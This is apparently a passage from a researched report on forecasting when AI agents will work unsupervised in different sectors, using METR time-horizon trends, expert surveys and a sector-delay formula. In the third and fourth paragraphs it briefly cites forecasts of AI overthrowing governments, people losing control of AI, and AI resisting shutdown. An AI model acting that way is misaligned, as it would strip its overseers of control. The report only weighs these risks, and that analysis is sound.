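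Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without more computing power or data from the outside world. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak for high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If no AI can fully automate AI research by 2029, Erdil's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04 and Kokotajlo's at least 0.25, where lower is better. Otherwise, Erdil's will score 0.64 and Kokotajlo's at most 0.25.

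Other forecasts from the same month are closer to Kokotajlo's. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

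These forecasts cover overall control as well as supervision. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control even as agents do more. The history of automated trading can't settle this disagreement, because no trading program could improve itself or resist a shutdown.

Both camps could be right about adoption, but in different places. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for customers or regulators, and Newsroom America reports a METR study suggesting that AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A hospital or a bank has to satisfy many more people. Even so, the public has adopted AI quickly. According to Epoch AI's page listing Yafah Edelman's work, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent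 in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, and one in five US workers said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. These polls did not measure how carefully people checked the AI's work.

### Adapting general forecasts to sectors

There are few forecasts of when a particular sector will let AI agents work unsupervised. AI research gets by far the most attention, but even there the questions are mostly about what agents will be able to do. The nearest equivalent for cyber defence is the small Tines survey of plans for 2027, whose respondents were closer than most AI experts to the decision about whether to allow unsupervised work.

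A forecaster can adapt a general forecast by estimating how far a sector lags behind software:

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

where k is the software horizon divided by the sector's horizon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a sector's horizon is a thousandth of the one for software, the delay is about three years with a doubling time of 3.6 months and almost six with seven months.

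That assumes the sector improves as fast as software. METR found broadly similar trends in other fields, including self-driving, but with less reliable data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Sectors without such checks may fall further behind.

The time people take to grant permission adds more uncertainty. Agricultural futures were on course to trail currency futures by about eight years in automation, although both traded electronically under the same regulator. If ability adds up to six years and permission up to eight, the experts' median of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks becomes a range from 2030 to 2044. Where errors do little harm, people may stop checking even earlier. General forecasts can therefore help to rank sectors, but they do little to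 show when a particular sector will lose supervision.

Better data on AI ability in each sector would narrow the range somewhat. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, finance, quantitative trading and software engineering. Results from repeated testing could replace guesses about k in those fields. The test leaves out government and real estate, where its makers expect AI to matter less.

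### The record so far

Recent forecasts of test results have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the horizon was about a working week.

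LEAP's forecasters made a similar mistake. The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and they expected it to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. A seven-month doubling time would have produced almost exactly the experts' median of 3.4 hours, while a four-month one would have produced 6.4 hours. The experts may have relied on the long-run trend after progress had sped up.

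Forecasts of useful work have erred in the other direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay was getting longer.

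Supervision depends on real work, so Naam's comparison is a reason to forecast later dates, especially for jobs that need judgement. It is a weaker reason where programs can check the results, as in much of coding. Forecasts of what AI will be permitted to do have almost no track record, and insiders' assurances, like the one LIFFE's board gave about floor trading in 1997, are a poor substitute for one.
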